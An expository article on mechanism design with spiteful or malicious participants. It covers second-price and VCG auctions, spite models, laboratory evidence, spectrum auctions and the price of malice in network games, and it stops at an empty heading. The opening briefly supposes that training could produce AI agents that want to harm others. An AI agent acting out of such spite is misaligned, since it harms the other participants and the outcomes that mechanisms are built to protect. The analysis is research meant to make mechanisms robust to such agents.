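# Mechanisms that stay safe when some participating AI agents are malicious

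## Truthful mechanisms and the kinds of participant they face

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to design rules for group decisions when the decision depends on information the participants hold. Auctions are the standard example. Other examples include elections and schemes for sharing the cost of a bridge. A government may want to sell a radio licence to the company that values it most, but it does not know which company that is, and any company it asks will give whatever answer serves its own interests. The designer therefore looks for rules under which self-interested answers still lead to the intended decision. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, compares this to the way computer scientists design protocols. The internet connected the two fields because its machines have to work together although their owners have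 different goals.

Most of the theory assumes that self-interest is the only motive. In *Computer Science and Game Theory*, Halpern (2008) describes the designer's problem as writing a game for agents "motivated only by self-interest". That description excludes a bidder who enjoys watching a rival overpay, a hijacked computer, and an AI agent that wants to harm others. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that training could produce such an AI agent where agents score well by hurting one another.

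### A sealed-bid auction

A mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports into an outcome and payments. Suppose three bidders value a painting at 100, 80 and 50. These values are private, meaning that each bidder knows her own and nothing the others know would change it. The dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design* points out that this assumption would fail if one bidder secretly knew the painting was a forgery. Each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bid wins. The winner's payoff is her value minus the price, and a loser's payoff is zero.

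Whether bidders report their true values depends on what the winner pays. If the winner pays nothing, all three will bid enormous amounts. If the winner pays her own bid, an honest bid of 100 earns her nothing, so the bidder with the highest value will bid less, ideally just above 80, though she has to guess that figure. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so she bids 100, pays 80 and gains 20.

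Her best strategy is now to bid her true value. Let $p$ be the highest bid among her rivals and $v$ her own value. Whatever she bids, she either wins and gets $v-p$ or loses and gets zero. Winning is better exactly when $v$ exceeds $p$, and a bid of $v$ wins in exactly those cases. She therefore does as well by bidding honestly as she would if she had seen all the other bids first.

That makes honest bidding a dominant strategy, meaning one that is at least as good as any alternative whatever the others do. Nash equilibrium is a weaker condition, in which each participant's strategy need only be best against the strategies the others are using, so nobody gains by changing theirs alone. A mechanism is called truthful if a self-interested participant does best by reporting honestly, whether as a dominant strategy or in equilibrium. Dominant-strategy truthfulness holds whatever the others report,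 but equilibrium truthfulness holds only while the others are honest too. In its Bayes-Nash form, it holds only on average, and participants must also share correct beliefs about the others' likely values. One malicious participant is enough to violate these conditions.

How much this matters depends on what participants can do. Nisan shows that one kind of equilibrium, in which honesty is best whatever values the others hold, falls short of dominance only because of actions that nobody takes in equilibrium. A sealed-bid auction allows no such actions, since any number could be somebody's honest value, but a protocol with many rounds of messages allows many.

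Participants also need a reason to take part. A mechanism is individually rational if an honest participant never ends up worse off than by staying out. The second-price auction meets this condition because an honest winner never pays more than her value and losers pay nothing.

### The VCG rule

The VCG mechanism, after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, extends the same idea from one painting to any choice among alternatives. Each participant $i$ reports a value $v_i(a)$ for every alternative $a$. The mechanism picks the alternative $a^*$ with the highest total reported value and charges participant $i$

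$$p_i=\max_b \sum_{j\neq i} v_j(b)-\sum_{j\neq i} v_j(a^*).$$

The first sum is the most the others could get without $i$, and the second is what they get with $i$ present. The payment is the loss that $i$'s presence causes the others, measured by their reports. In a single-item auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose three departments of a firm must choose either more memory or more storage for a shared server. Department A values memory at 30 and B values it at 20, while C values storage at 40, and none of them values the other upgrade. Memory wins by 50 to 40. Without A, storage would have won and given the others 40. With A, they get only 20, so A pays the difference of 20. By the same calculation, B pays 10. C pays nothing because it doesn't change the outcome. After paying, A and B each gain 10.

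Honesty is dominant because participant $i$'s payoff is $v_i(a^*)+\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(a^*)$ minus a term that does not depend on $i$'s report. When $i$ reports honestly, the mechanism maximises the sum of the first two terms, so a false report cannot increase $i$'s payoff. No mechanism that makes honesty dominant and always picks the best alternative can also guarantee that payments sum to zero. According to *Mechanism Design*, a mechanism can always pick the best alternative and have payments that sum to zero if designers accept Bayes-Nash truthfulness instead.

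### What the participants want

A self-interested participant cares about $u_i=v_i(a)-p_i$ and nothing else. Everything above assumes participants of this kind.

A spiteful participant also gains from lower payoffs for others. The commonest model is a weighted sum, which Fiat, Karlin and colleagues (2018), in *Approaching Utopia*, write as

$$\hat u_i=u_i+\sum_{j\neq i}\gamma_{ij}\,u_j .$$

A negative weight $\gamma_{ij}$ means that $i$ wants $j$ to do badly. At $-0.5$, participant $i$ will give up as much as 50 cents to cost $j$ a dollar. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, keeps the weight between $-1$ and 1, so that nobody cares more about others than about himself. He wanted to explain laboratory results from games such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or refuses, leaving both with nothing.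 Many players refused offers of 30% or more, which a self-interested player would never do. Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003), in *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*, apply the weight only when a bidder loses, and only to the winner's surplus. They find that bidders in a second-price auction then bid above their values. Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham, in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, vary the weight from pure self-interest to caring only about competitors' losses, and call bidders at the latter extreme "completely malicious".

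Spite can also be much weaker than that. Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan (2025), in *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents*, study participants who put their own payoff first but, between two reports that pay them the same, choose the one that leaves others worse off. A mechanism passes the paper's test if, when everyone else is honest, no participant can misreport to raise her own payoff, or to keep it level while lowering someone else's and raising no one's. The second-price auction fails because a loser gets zero from every losing bid and can choose the one that costs the winner most. Firms that meet again outside the auction have commercial reasons to do this. In Israel's 2020 5G spectrum auction, the Cellcom group paid 30% more than the Pelephone group for an inferior bundle, and Cellcom's chief executive later complained that the others "chose to hurt us". He had an interest in saying so,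 and Cellcom's court challenge to the auction failed.

A malicious participant, which computer scientists call Byzantine, may do anything, including causing harm at its own expense. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) counts broken or misconfigured machines as Byzantine, as well as those "ascribing value to harm inflicted on the system or its users". It also includes self-interested machines that collude, because its incentives work on machines one at a time. Brandt and colleagues' "completely malicious" bidder is a narrower category, since it has a known objective and an analyst can work out its best bid. The analyst knows nothing about a Byzantine participant, so no fine is certain to deter it, and guarantees have to assume a limit on the number of such participants. Aiyer and colleagues point out that no such limit is believable where every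 participant might gain by cheating, so treating everyone who breaks the rules as Byzantine does not work in that case.

### Two kinds of harm and three kinds of safety

Harm can fall on other participants or on the outcome, and either can happen without the other. *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks* (Zhong and Angeli, 2025) studies distributed optimisation, in which agents with private costs exchange estimates until they agree on the point that minimises the total cost. The paper cites a result by Sundaram and Gharesifard that a single malicious agent can drive some of these algorithms to any value, which ruins the outcome for everyone. An agent that swaps its true cost function for another may be impossible to catch, because it looks just like an honest agent with unusual costs.

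Adding VCG payments creates another opportunity for manipulation. The agents run one optimisation to choose the outcome, then another for each participant, with that participant left out, to calculate its bill. An agent can be honest in the first run and lie in the one that sets a neighbour's bill, so that the outcome is correct but the neighbour overpays. Zhong and Angeli say that earlier work on running such mechanisms across a network neglected this manipulation, which is easy to overlook if one assumes that agents lie only when they gain by it.

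So a claim that a mechanism is "safe" against malicious participants can mean at least three things:

- Incentive safety: honest participants still have reason to be honest.
- Payoff safety: honest participants end up about as well off as they would have been without the malicious ones.
- Outcome safety: the decision is still the right one, judged by the honest participants' true values or by whatever standard the designer set.

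A mechanism can have some of these properties without the others. One that always buys storage, whatever participants report, has incentive and payoff safety because no report changes anything, but it will often buy the wrong upgrade. Aiyer and colleagues distinguish protocols that self-interested machines do best to follow exactly from a wider class in which such machines may deviate for their own benefit and the service's guarantees still hold.

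A dominant strategy gives incentive safety whatever malicious participants do, and it gives neither of the other two. This follows from the definition. Honesty is dominant for $i$ if, for every list of reports $v_{-i}$ from the others and every lie $v_i'$,

$$v_i(a)-p_i(v_i,v_{-i})\;\ge\; v_i(a')-p_i(v_i',v_{-i}),$$

where $a$ is the outcome after the honest report and $a'$ the outcome after the lie. The others' reports can be sincere, mistaken or vicious, and the inequality still holds. But they are the same on both sides. The inequality compares $i$'s options within one situation and puts no limit on how bad the situation is. Nor does it mention whether $a$ is a good choice by anyone's true values.

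The server example shows all of this at work. A and B report honestly, and C's true value for storage stays at 40.

| C's report for storage | Upgrade chosen | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff | True value of the upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (honest) | memory | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| 49 | memory | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| 60 | storage | 0 | 0 | −10 | 40 |

If C reports 49, it takes away nine tenths of what A and B gained and pays nothing. The outcome is still right, and VCG charges participants only for harm they cause by changing the outcome, so C is not charged for raising A's and B's payments. If C reports 60, it gets the wrong upgrade bought and loses 10, which would stop a self-interested department but might not stop a malicious one. A still cannot do better than report truthfully. To get memory chosen when C reports 60, A would have to report more than 40, and would then pay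 40 for something worth 30.

Individual rationality limits the damage, and in the table no honest department falls below zero. Payoff safety is a stronger requirement, since A was 10 ahead before C misbehaved. The limit also holds only if no alternative has negative value for anyone. If storage would cost A 15 in lost work, a high enough report from C would leave A 15 below zero.

Under VCG, a bidder who cares only about her own payoff has no reason to misreport, even if she suspects that others are spiteful. Fiat and colleagues suggest at one point that the mere idea of spite could give bidders such a reason even when no bidder is spiteful, but their later proof relies on honesty staying dominant for bidders who care only about their own payoff. Suspicion does damage if it changes what people want. It can in Levine's model, because the weight a player puts on an opponent's payoff depends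 partly on how spiteful he believes the opponent to be. Someone with no spite of his own then becomes spiteful towards a person he suspects of it. Levine could not fit the ultimatum data without some such effect.

### Why spite cannot go into the reports

Fiat and colleagues give two reasons why unmodified VCG cannot handle spite as just another reported preference, even if it can handle any preferences over outcomes.

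The proof that honesty is a dominant strategy in VCG fails when participants are spiteful. It assumes that each participant's utility is their value for the outcome minus their own payment, so $i$'s report affects $i$'s payoff only by changing which alternative wins. But a spiteful participant's utility contains $\gamma_{ij}u_j$, and $u_j$ includes $j$'s payment, which the mechanism calculates partly from $i$'s report. The report can therefore also affect $i$'s payoff by changing what $j$ pays. It is unclear what $i$ should report in the first place, because how much $i$ minds $j$ winning depends on how much $j$ values the prize and what $j$ will pay for it, and $i$ knows neither when reporting.

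The other reason would remain even if someone solved the first. VCG maximises total welfare, so someone has to decide whether welfare includes spite, such as pleasure at another's loss. Suppose a prize worth 100 can go to one person free of charge, and three rivals each suffer a loss equal to half of that person's gain. The total is $100-150=-50$, so a mechanism that counts spite should destroy the prize. Few designers would want that, and each additional spiteful rival would lower the total further.

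A designer with a goal other than welfare can avoid the welfare question. In *Optimal Auctions for Spiteful Bidders*, Tang and Sandholm (2012) design an auction to maximize the seller's revenue when bidders are spiteful. Oddly, it sometimes pays losing bidders a subsidy when another bidder wins the item. Fiat and colleagues stay with welfare but give each participant two utility functions, a base utility without spite and a modified one with it. They assume that participants act on the modified utility, but they judge the mechanism by the base one.

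## How a spiteful bidder exploits a second-price auction

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the runner-up's bid. A self-interested bidder has no reason to lie about its value, but a spiteful bidder may overbid to make the winner pay more.

Suppose two bidders value an item at $10 and $8, and both bid honestly. The first wins, pays $8 and gains $2. Now suppose the second bidder learns that her rival has bid $10, and she raises her own bid from $8 to $9.99. She still loses and pays nothing, but he now pays $9.99. His profit falls from $2 to one cent, and the seller gets the difference. The item still goes to the person who values it most and neither bidder loses money, so checking only those two properties would not reveal a problem.

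To do this safely, she has to know his bid, not just his value. If he expects her to bid 9.99, he can bid 9. She then wins and pays 9 for an item worth 8 to her, while he gives up a profit of only one cent. *Spite and Counter-Spite in Auctions* (Nishimura, Cason and colleagues, 2007) finds that high-value bidders do underbid in this way when everyone knows everyone's values. Brandt and colleagues find that publishing the values lowers the seller's revenue in second-price auctions with spiteful bidders and raises it in first-price auctions, where the winner pays her own bid.

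A spiteful bidder usually knows neither her rival's bid nor his value. Suppose the item is worth 8 dollars to her, and she knows only that his value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 dollars and that he bids honestly. Bidding 9.99 is then a poor way to hurt him, because she wins 999 times in 1,000 and, in about a fifth of all auctions, pays more than the item is worth to her, by a dollar on average. A smaller overbid does much more harm for each dollar she loses. Bidding 8.50 instead of 8 costs her 1.25 cents on average and costs him 8.75 cents, seven times as much.

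### How far above her value she bids

Morgan and colleagues turn this trade-off into a bidding rule. In their model, bidder $i$'s utility is

$$u_i=\begin{cases} v_i-p_i & \text{if } i \text{ wins,}\\ -\alpha\,(v_k-p_k) & \text{if another bidder } k \text{ wins.}\end{cases}$$

The spite weight $\alpha$ is the earlier $\gamma_{ij}$ with its sign reversed, so a larger $\alpha$ means more spite. All bidders have the same $\alpha$ and draw their values independently from the same distribution.

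Take two bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, who both follow the same rising bidding rule $b(v)$. In equilibrium, a bidder with value $v$ cannot gain by bidding slightly more or slightly less, which requires

$$\alpha(1-v)=\frac{(1+\alpha)\,(b(v)-v)}{b'(v)}.$$

The left side is the benefit of a slightly higher bid. With probability $1-v$ the rival has the higher value and wins, and each extra cent she bids adds a cent to what he pays, which is worth $\alpha$ cents to her. The right side is the loss from also beating rivals who bid just above her original bid. There are fewer such rivals when the bidding rule is steeper. Each time she beats one, she loses $b(v)-v$ in money, plus satisfaction worth $\alpha$ times that amount, because the rival would otherwise have overpaid.

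If she bids exactly her value, the right side is zero and the left side is not. Any spite at all therefore makes overbidding worthwhile, unless she has the highest possible value and there is nobody above her to hurt. The solution is

$$b(v)=\frac{1+\alpha}{1+2\alpha}\,v+\frac{\alpha}{1+2\alpha}.$$

The same formula holds for any number of bidders, because a small change in her bid matters only when exactly one rival is above her. In a first-price auction with $n$ bidders, the equilibrium bid is

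$$b(v)=\left(1-\frac{1}{n+\alpha(n-1)}\right)v .$$

Brandt and colleagues weight the two motives differently. A bidder in their model maximises $(1-s)$ times her own profit minus $s$ times the sum of the others' profits, with $s$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\alpha=s/(1-s)$ converts one scale to the other, and the second-price bid becomes $(v+s)/(1+s)$, as Vetsikas and Jennings (2007) show in *Outperforming the Competition in Multi-Unit Sealed Bid Auctions*. The models agree because only the winner ever has a profit. The $s$ scale is useful because it includes the completely malicious bidder, at $s=1$, who would need an infinite $\alpha$.

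The table applies these formulas to two bidders with values between $0 and $10. The first two columns of bids are for a bidder whose value is $8.

| Spite | Second-price bid | First-price bid | Average revenue, second-price | Average revenue, first-price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8.00 | 4.00 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| $\alpha=0.5$ | 8.50 | 4.80 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| $\alpha=1$ | 8.67 | 5.33 | 5.56 | 4.44 |
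| completely malicious | 9.00 | 8.00 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

A bidder who values the item at $8 and minds her rival's profit as much as her own losses bids only 67 cents above her value when she cannot see his bid. Even a completely malicious bidder, who does not care about her own money, stops at $9, because her rival is overbidding too and she would rather he win at a price above his value than win herself.

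A bidder can have a weight of 1 without ill will. In a two-player contest where the higher profit wins, cutting the rival's profit by a dollar helps a bidder as much as earning another dollar. Vetsikas and Jennings mention the Trading Agent Competition, a tournament for bidding software, as a setting where participants have this kind of goal.

### Why revenue depends on the type of auction

Under the revenue equivalence theorem, first-price and second-price auctions earn the seller the same amount on average if bidders care only about their own expected profit and their values are drawn independently from one distribution. In the table, the two auctions earn the same in the first and last rows but not in the two rows between. Brandt and colleagues find that, in general, the two earn the same only if all bidders are self-interested or all are completely malicious.

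The reason is that a losing bid can raise the price the winner pays in a second-price auction, but not in a first-price auction. A spiteful bidder in a first-price auction can therefore hurt her rival only by taking the item from him, while in a second-price auction she can also hurt him when he wins. The proof of the theorem fails for spiteful bidders because it relies on a bidder with the lowest possible value expecting a payoff of zero in either auction. A spiteful bidder with that value still never wins, but she minds the winner's profit, which differs between the auctions. Tang and Sandholm prove a version of the theorem that allows for spite, and use it to confirm that second-price auctions earn more when there are two bidders with uniformly distributed values.

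Spite raises bids most among people with high values in a first-price auction, but among people with low values in a second-price auction, because those people are the most likely to lose and therefore to set the price someone else pays.

In Morgan and colleagues' model, an English auction, in which the price climbs until one bidder is left, earns as much as a second-price auction, even though most bidders behave honestly. While three or more people are still bidding, anyone who leaves knows that she is not setting the final price, so she may as well drop out when the price reaches her own value. The last two are then willing to bid as high as they would have in a sealed second-price auction.

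### Bidders with unequal spite

If all bidders are equally spiteful, they all follow the same bidding rule, so the bidder with the highest value still wins. Spite only raises the price the winner pays. *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions* (Sharma and Sandholm, 2010) shows that when some bidders are more spiteful than others, the bidder with the lower value bids more and wins at some pairs of values. This happens because each bidder's best bid depends on her own spite weight $\alpha$, so two bidders with different weights cannot follow the same rule in equilibrium.

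This example uses a first-price auction with values from 0 to 10 dollars. A bidder with a value of 9 and a spite weight of 0.1 bids 4.6, and a bidder with a value of 7 and a spite weight of 0.7 bids 5.3. The item goes to the bidder who values it less, which wastes 2 dollars of value. The gap between the bids is larger than the difference in spite alone would produce. The less spiteful bidder has less reason to raise her bid to deny her rival a profit, because he bids so high that he would make little by winning. He bids more aggressively because she stands to make a large profit.

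The exact figures cannot be right, however. By the paper's own formulas, the milder bidder never bids above 5.1, even with a value of 10, so her rival could bid less than 5.3 and still win. The same problem affects a second result, that first-price auctions earn more than second-price ones when one bidder is much more spiteful than the other. In the paper's example, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the more spiteful bidder pays as much as 9.0 against a rival who never bids above 5.0, so the revenue result is doubtful. The misallocation does not depend on these numbers, because it follows from the two bidders using different rules.

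In a second-price auction, the item can also go to a bidder who doesn't value it most, mainly when values are low, because spite raises low-value bids the most. A spiteful bidder who wins with a low value may well pay more than the item is worth to her.

### What people do in the laboratory

In experiments, people often bid above their values in second-price auctions. Spite could explain this, and so could several other things.

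Bidders may also overbid because they enjoy winning. If winning any item is worth an extra dollar to them, they will bid a dollar above their value for it. Or they may overbid by mistake. Suppose someone with a value of $8 bids $9 against an honest rival whose value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $10. The overbid costs her money only if his bid falls between $8 and $9, which happens one time in ten, and her average loss over all auctions is 5 cents. She could keep making this mistake for a long time without noticing. Experimenters find much less overbidding in English auctions, where she would see the price pass her value. In *Optimistic Irrationality and Overbidding in Private Value Auctions*, Georganas, Levin and McGee (2016) model such errors as the result of misplaced optimism.

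Risk aversion cannot explain overbidding in a second-price auction, because bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy there regardless of risk attitude. In first-price auctions, where people also bid above the standard prediction, risk aversion explains the data exactly as well as spite does. Morgan and colleagues prove that for every spite weight, some degree of risk aversion produces identical bids. They cite a two-bidder experiment by Holt and Sherman in which people bid about 0.667 times their value. A spite weight of 1 predicts this, and a common form of risk aversion predicts roughly the same. The result counts against joy of winning, which would have raised all bids by a constant.

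Replacing the human rivals with computers can help show whether spite causes overbidding, since there is little point in spiting a computer. Morgan and colleagues suggested this test and expected much less overbidding. Kagel and Levin's (2008) survey of auction experiments, *Auctions*, describes a study by Neugebauer and Selten in which people played 100 first-price auctions against computerised rivals. Averaged over the whole session, 75% of them overbid if they learned the winning price after each loss, and 41% to 48% did so under two other kinds of feedback. Overbidding in first-price auctions is therefore weak evidence of spite, since it is common even when bidders have no human rivals.

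Second-price auctions are more informative, particularly when experimenters vary what bidders know about each other. In *Understanding Overbidding in Second Price Auctions*, Cooper and Fang (2008) gave some bidders noisy signals about an opponent's value. Small and medium overbids were more common when bidders thought the opponent's value was close to their own, which fits a version of the joy-of-winning explanation. Large overbids were more common when bidders thought the opponent's value was much higher. Cooper and Fang interpret these as spite, which is plausible because a much stronger opponent has more profit to lose and is more likely to outbid the overbidder. In *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions*, Nishimura, Cason and colleagues (2011) told bidders each other's exact values. Low-value bidders overbid more often than high-value ones, as we would expect if they were spiteful.

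In both experiments an overbidder could still win by accident, so some overbids may have been mistakes or attempts to win. *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness* (Kimbrough and Reiss, 2012) removed that risk. Its 48 participants, students at Maastricht University, each took part in 16 auctions in groups of three. They submitted initial bids, learned the highest one, and then submitted final bids no lower than their initial ones. The highest final bidder won and paid the second-highest final bid. Anyone who did not win could buy an identical item afterwards at a fixed price, so losing the auction was often the sensible choice. A student who had decided not to win could leave her bid alone or raise it to just below the announced maximum. Raising it cost her nothing and could only increase the price the winner paid. The winner could not tell that anyone had done this, which rules out revenge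 and sending a message as motives.

Of the 768 final bids, 383 came from students who were not trying to win. In nearly 70% of these, the student either did not raise her bid at all or raised it as far as she safely could. Of the 45 students who had the opportunity to do harm, 5 did the maximum every time and 6 never did any. The amount of money at stake for the winner made no detectable difference.

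Some of these students may have had another reason to raise a bid, such as bringing it up to their own value. Kimbrough and Reiss compared final bids with values and with the fixed price, but neither seemed to explain the pattern, so this is the clearest evidence that people will raise a stranger's bill when it is free. It does not show how much they would pay to do so, which is what $\alpha$ measures. The students' behaviour fits the weaker kind of spite that Aradhye and colleagues study, in which people hurt others only when it costs them nothing.

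Spite appears to be rarer when the spiteful person also loses something. In *Spite vs. risk*, Kirchkamp and Mill (2019) gave 244 participants at the University of Jena six choices between ways of dividing points with another person. Reducing the other person's points never earned the chooser anything, and in three of the choices it also reduced the chooser's own points. Only 18% of participants ever reduced the other person's points, and 12% did so when it meant losing some of their own. The setting also differs from an auction, where competition may bring out spite that a calm choice between allocations does not.

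The main purpose of that experiment was to compare spite with risk aversion. Kirchkamp and Mill measured each participant's spite in three ways (the point choices, a questionnaire and a task adapted from Kimbrough and Reiss) and measured risk aversion with a series of lottery choices. They then had 106 participants bid in first-price auctions and 138 in second-price all-pay auctions, where the higher of two bidders gets the item but both pay the lower bid. The all-pay rule is useful because the two explanations predict different bids under it. Risk-averse bidders should bid less than the standard prediction at every value, because they pay even when they lose, while spiteful bidders should bid more, except at high values.

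In the all-pay auction, a model with a spite weight of 0.66 fitted the bids significantly better than one with no spite, and adding risk aversion to the model without spite did not improve its fit. Participants who scored higher on spite also overbid more. In the first-price auction, neither the spite score nor the risk score predicted a participant's average overbid, and more spiteful participants raised their bids less steeply as their values rose, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

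Kirchkamp and Mill's result supports the theory of spiteful bidding, but they did not test the ordinary second-price auction, where losers pay nothing, so it is unclear how much the theory explains in that format. Their three spite scores were also only weakly correlated, and the questionnaire did not correlate significantly with either behavioural task, so the scores may reflect several different dispositions.

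### Raising rivals' payments in spectrum auctions

Governments have sold radio spectrum through combinatorial clock auctions, which give bidders much the same free opportunity as the Maastricht experiment. Telecoms companies bid for packages of frequency blocks in two stages. In the clock stage, the auctioneer announces prices, each company names the package it wants, and prices rise until companies no longer ask for more blocks than are available. In the supplementary round, companies submit sealed bids for as many packages as they like. The auctioneer chooses the combination of bids with the highest total and sets payments roughly on the VCG principle, so each winner's payment depends on the others' bids.

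Aradhye and colleagues explain how a company can harm its rivals without risk to itself. In the supplementary round, it can place a "knock-out" bid that guarantees it the package it held at the end of the clock stage. If the clock stage has allocated every block, any further bids it makes will not change who gets what and will only raise what other companies pay.

Suppose two companies, A and B, each finish the clock stage with two of the four available blocks. A bids 100 for its two blocks and 130 for all four, and B bids 100 for its two. The best allocation is two blocks each, for a total of 200. Under VCG, B pays what A would have gained if B had stayed away, which is $130-100=30$. If A raises its bid for all four blocks to 190, the allocation does not change, because 190 is still less than 200. B's bill triples to 90, while A's bill stays the same because it depends on B's bids. In this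 simplified version, A would have to know B's bid to be sure of the outcome, but the knock-out bid removes that need.

The example also shows that a large bill does not prove spite. If A values all four blocks at 190, its bid is honest and B's bill of 90 is the correct VCG payment. The payments are the same whether A's bid is honest or spiteful, and only A knows which it is.

Aradhye and colleagues give spectrum sales as examples of spiteful bidding. In Switzerland's 2012 auction, Sunrise paid 34% more than Swisscom for an inferior package. We can't tell from the payments whether this difference was due to spite, because that depends on whether Sunrise's rivals bid more for additional spectrum than they thought it was worth.

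In Austria's 2013 spectrum auction, companies bid very aggressively in the sealed-bid stage, and revenue reached 2 billion euros. Georg Serentschy, a managing director at the Austrian regulator, called the price surprisingly high and attributed it to the bidders' "consistently offensive strategy". That doesn't show that they were spiteful, since companies that badly wanted more spectrum could have bid the same way. The regulator also had an interest in attributing the price to the bidders' conduct rather than to its own auction design.

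A company that bids only to raise the price a competitor pays may have an ordinary commercial reason. Morgan and colleagues point out that a company short of cash becomes a weaker competitor if it overpays for its licences. This motive leads to the same bids as malice, but the difference matters when a regulator considers penalties, because a company that acts for profit will stop if the fine exceeds the gain.

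In Israel's 2020 5G auction, Cellcom paid more than Pelephone and 80% more than Partner. Partner's package was no better than Cellcom's, and all three groups won enough spectrum to run a 5G network. Cellcom's chief executive accused the others and said his own company had chosen not to hurt them. If that is true, Cellcom saw the opportunity and declined it, but his statement is not evidence of what Pelephone and Partner intended.

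## How much damage malicious players do in shared systems

When a spiteful bidder raises a price, only the winner pays it, but in a computer or road network, one participant's choices can affect thousands of others. A few malicious participants may therefore do harm out of proportion to their number. The usual way to measure this harm is to compare the total cost at equilibrium with and without them.

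The comparison builds on the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium of self-interested players divided by the lowest total cost they could reach by cooperating. Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006), in *When Selfish Meets Evil*, added the price of malice. Let $C_b$ be the total cost to the other players in the worst equilibrium when $b$ players are malicious, and let $OPT$ be the lowest possible total cost. Then

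$$\text{PoM}(b)=\frac{C_b/OPT}{C_0/OPT}=\frac{C_b}{C_0}.$$

A ratio of 2 means that malicious players double the honest players' costs. The ratio excludes the malicious players' own costs, because otherwise they could raise it just by hurting themselves. It therefore measures payoff safety for the honest players as a group.

### The inoculation game

Moscibroda and colleagues apply the measure to a grid of $n$ computers, each linked to its immediate neighbours. Each computer either pays 1 for protection or goes without. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads through all the unprotected computers it can reach, and each infected computer loses $L$. An unprotected computer in a connected group of $k$ unprotected computers therefore has an expected loss of $Lk/n$, so buying protection is worthwhile only if the group is larger than $n/L$.

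In a grid of 99 rows and 100 columns with $L=100$, protecting every second column is an equilibrium. Each unprotected column has 99 nodes and a 1% risk of infection, so its nodes expect to lose 1, which equals the cost of protection. The total cost is 9,900. No equilibrium is worse, because a node can always limit its cost to 1 by buying protection. Protecting every fifth row and column instead would cut the total to about 4,500, but this is not an equilibrium. A protected node between two blocks of 16 nodes could drop its protection, joining the blocks, and face an expected loss of only 0.33. It would ignore the extra risk to its neighbours. Schmid (2008), in *Dynamics and Cooperation*, proves that the price of anarchy grows in proportion to $(n/L)^{1/3}$.

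A malicious node in this game claims to be protected when it is not. If nine malicious nodes sit in nine neighbouring protected columns, one in each, and the honest nodes suspect nothing, each malicious node opens a gap between two unprotected columns. Ten unprotected columns then become a single group of 999 nodes, and the expected loss for an honest node in that group rises to about 10.

| Situation on the grid | Total cost to honest nodes |
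|---|---|
| Every fifth row and column protected | 4,534 |
| No malicious nodes, worst equilibrium | 9,900 |
| 9 malicious nodes, nobody suspects | 18,891 |
| 49 malicious nodes, nobody suspects | 254,851 |
| 9 malicious nodes, the others know the number and plan for the worst | 5,882 |

Malicious nodes can nearly double the cost even when they make up fewer than one node in a thousand. Schmid finds that the price of malice is of order $1+b^2/L$ when malicious nodes are few compared with honest ones. It grows with the square of $b$ because each extra gap enlarges the group and raises the risk for everyone already in it. About $L/2$ malicious nodes can connect every unprotected column to the rest, and at that point the price levels off at order $L$.

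In the last row of the table, honest nodes know that there are nine malicious nodes but not where they are. Schmid assumes that honest nodes are extremely risk-averse, so each minimises its cost in the worst arrangement it can imagine. The honest nodes protect nine extra nodes in each open column, which leaves groups of nine. Even if all nine malicious nodes are in one column, the group there has only 99 nodes. The honest nodes' cost is lower than in the worst equilibrium without malice, because fear makes them add some of the protection that they had been too selfish to add for their neighbours' sake.

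Schmid calls the inverse of the price of malice the fear factor. He proves that for risk-averse nodes the price is at least $\sqrt{\pi}/48$, or about 0.04. This rules out an improvement of more than about 27 times but does not prove any improvement. As a group, these nodes cannot do worse than in the table's 9,900 equilibrium. Each can buy protection for 1, so it never accepts a worst case above 1, and its expected cost cannot exceed its worst case. The 5,882 figure comes from one equilibrium, and others may cost more.

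The malicious nodes contribute nothing to this gain. If the honest nodes mistakenly believed that nine malicious nodes existed, they would pay 5,809.

### Malicious traffic

Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou (2008), in *Congestion Games with Malicious Players*, study traffic that slows down as roads fill up. Rational drivers choose the quickest route from a start to a finish. One malicious player controls a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the traffic and routes it so as to maximise the delay of everyone else. If $D(\varepsilon)$ is the rational drivers' delay at the worst equilibrium, the price of malice is a rate:

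$$\text{PoM}=\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{D(\varepsilon)-D(0)}{\varepsilon\,D(0)}.$$

At a price of 9, replacing 1% of the ordinary traffic with malicious traffic adds about 9% to the delay.

Ten parallel roads can produce exactly this price. Suppose the delay on each road is proportional to its traffic, and connecting roads with no delay let a vehicle drive along all ten in one trip. A rational driver uses one road, but a malicious driver uses all ten and so does ten times the damage. With $m$ roads the price is $d(m-1)$, where $d$ measures how steeply delay rises with traffic and equals 1 here.

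Malicious traffic may do little harm in some networks. *The Effect of Malice on Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing Games* (Chakrabarty, Karande and Sangwan, 2009) considers parallel links whose delays rise linearly with traffic, with a planner routing all the honest traffic. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the traffic is malicious, the honest traffic's average delay is at most $1+\alpha/2$ times what it would be if the planner routed everything, so 10% malicious traffic adds at most 5% to the delay. Malicious traffic also does no more harm than the same amount of selfish traffic would. Both results depend on the layout, and adding one path that runs through every link makes the harm proportional to the number of links.

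Gairing's *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* replaces the stream of traffic with a finite number of players, each of whom is malicious with some probability. When delays are linear and every player is equally likely to be malicious, the price of malice grows in proportion to the expected number of malicious players, $\Delta$. The paper's bounds put it between 1.2 and 1.6 when $\Delta=1$, and between 2.8 and 3.6 when $\Delta=5$.

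### The windfall of malice

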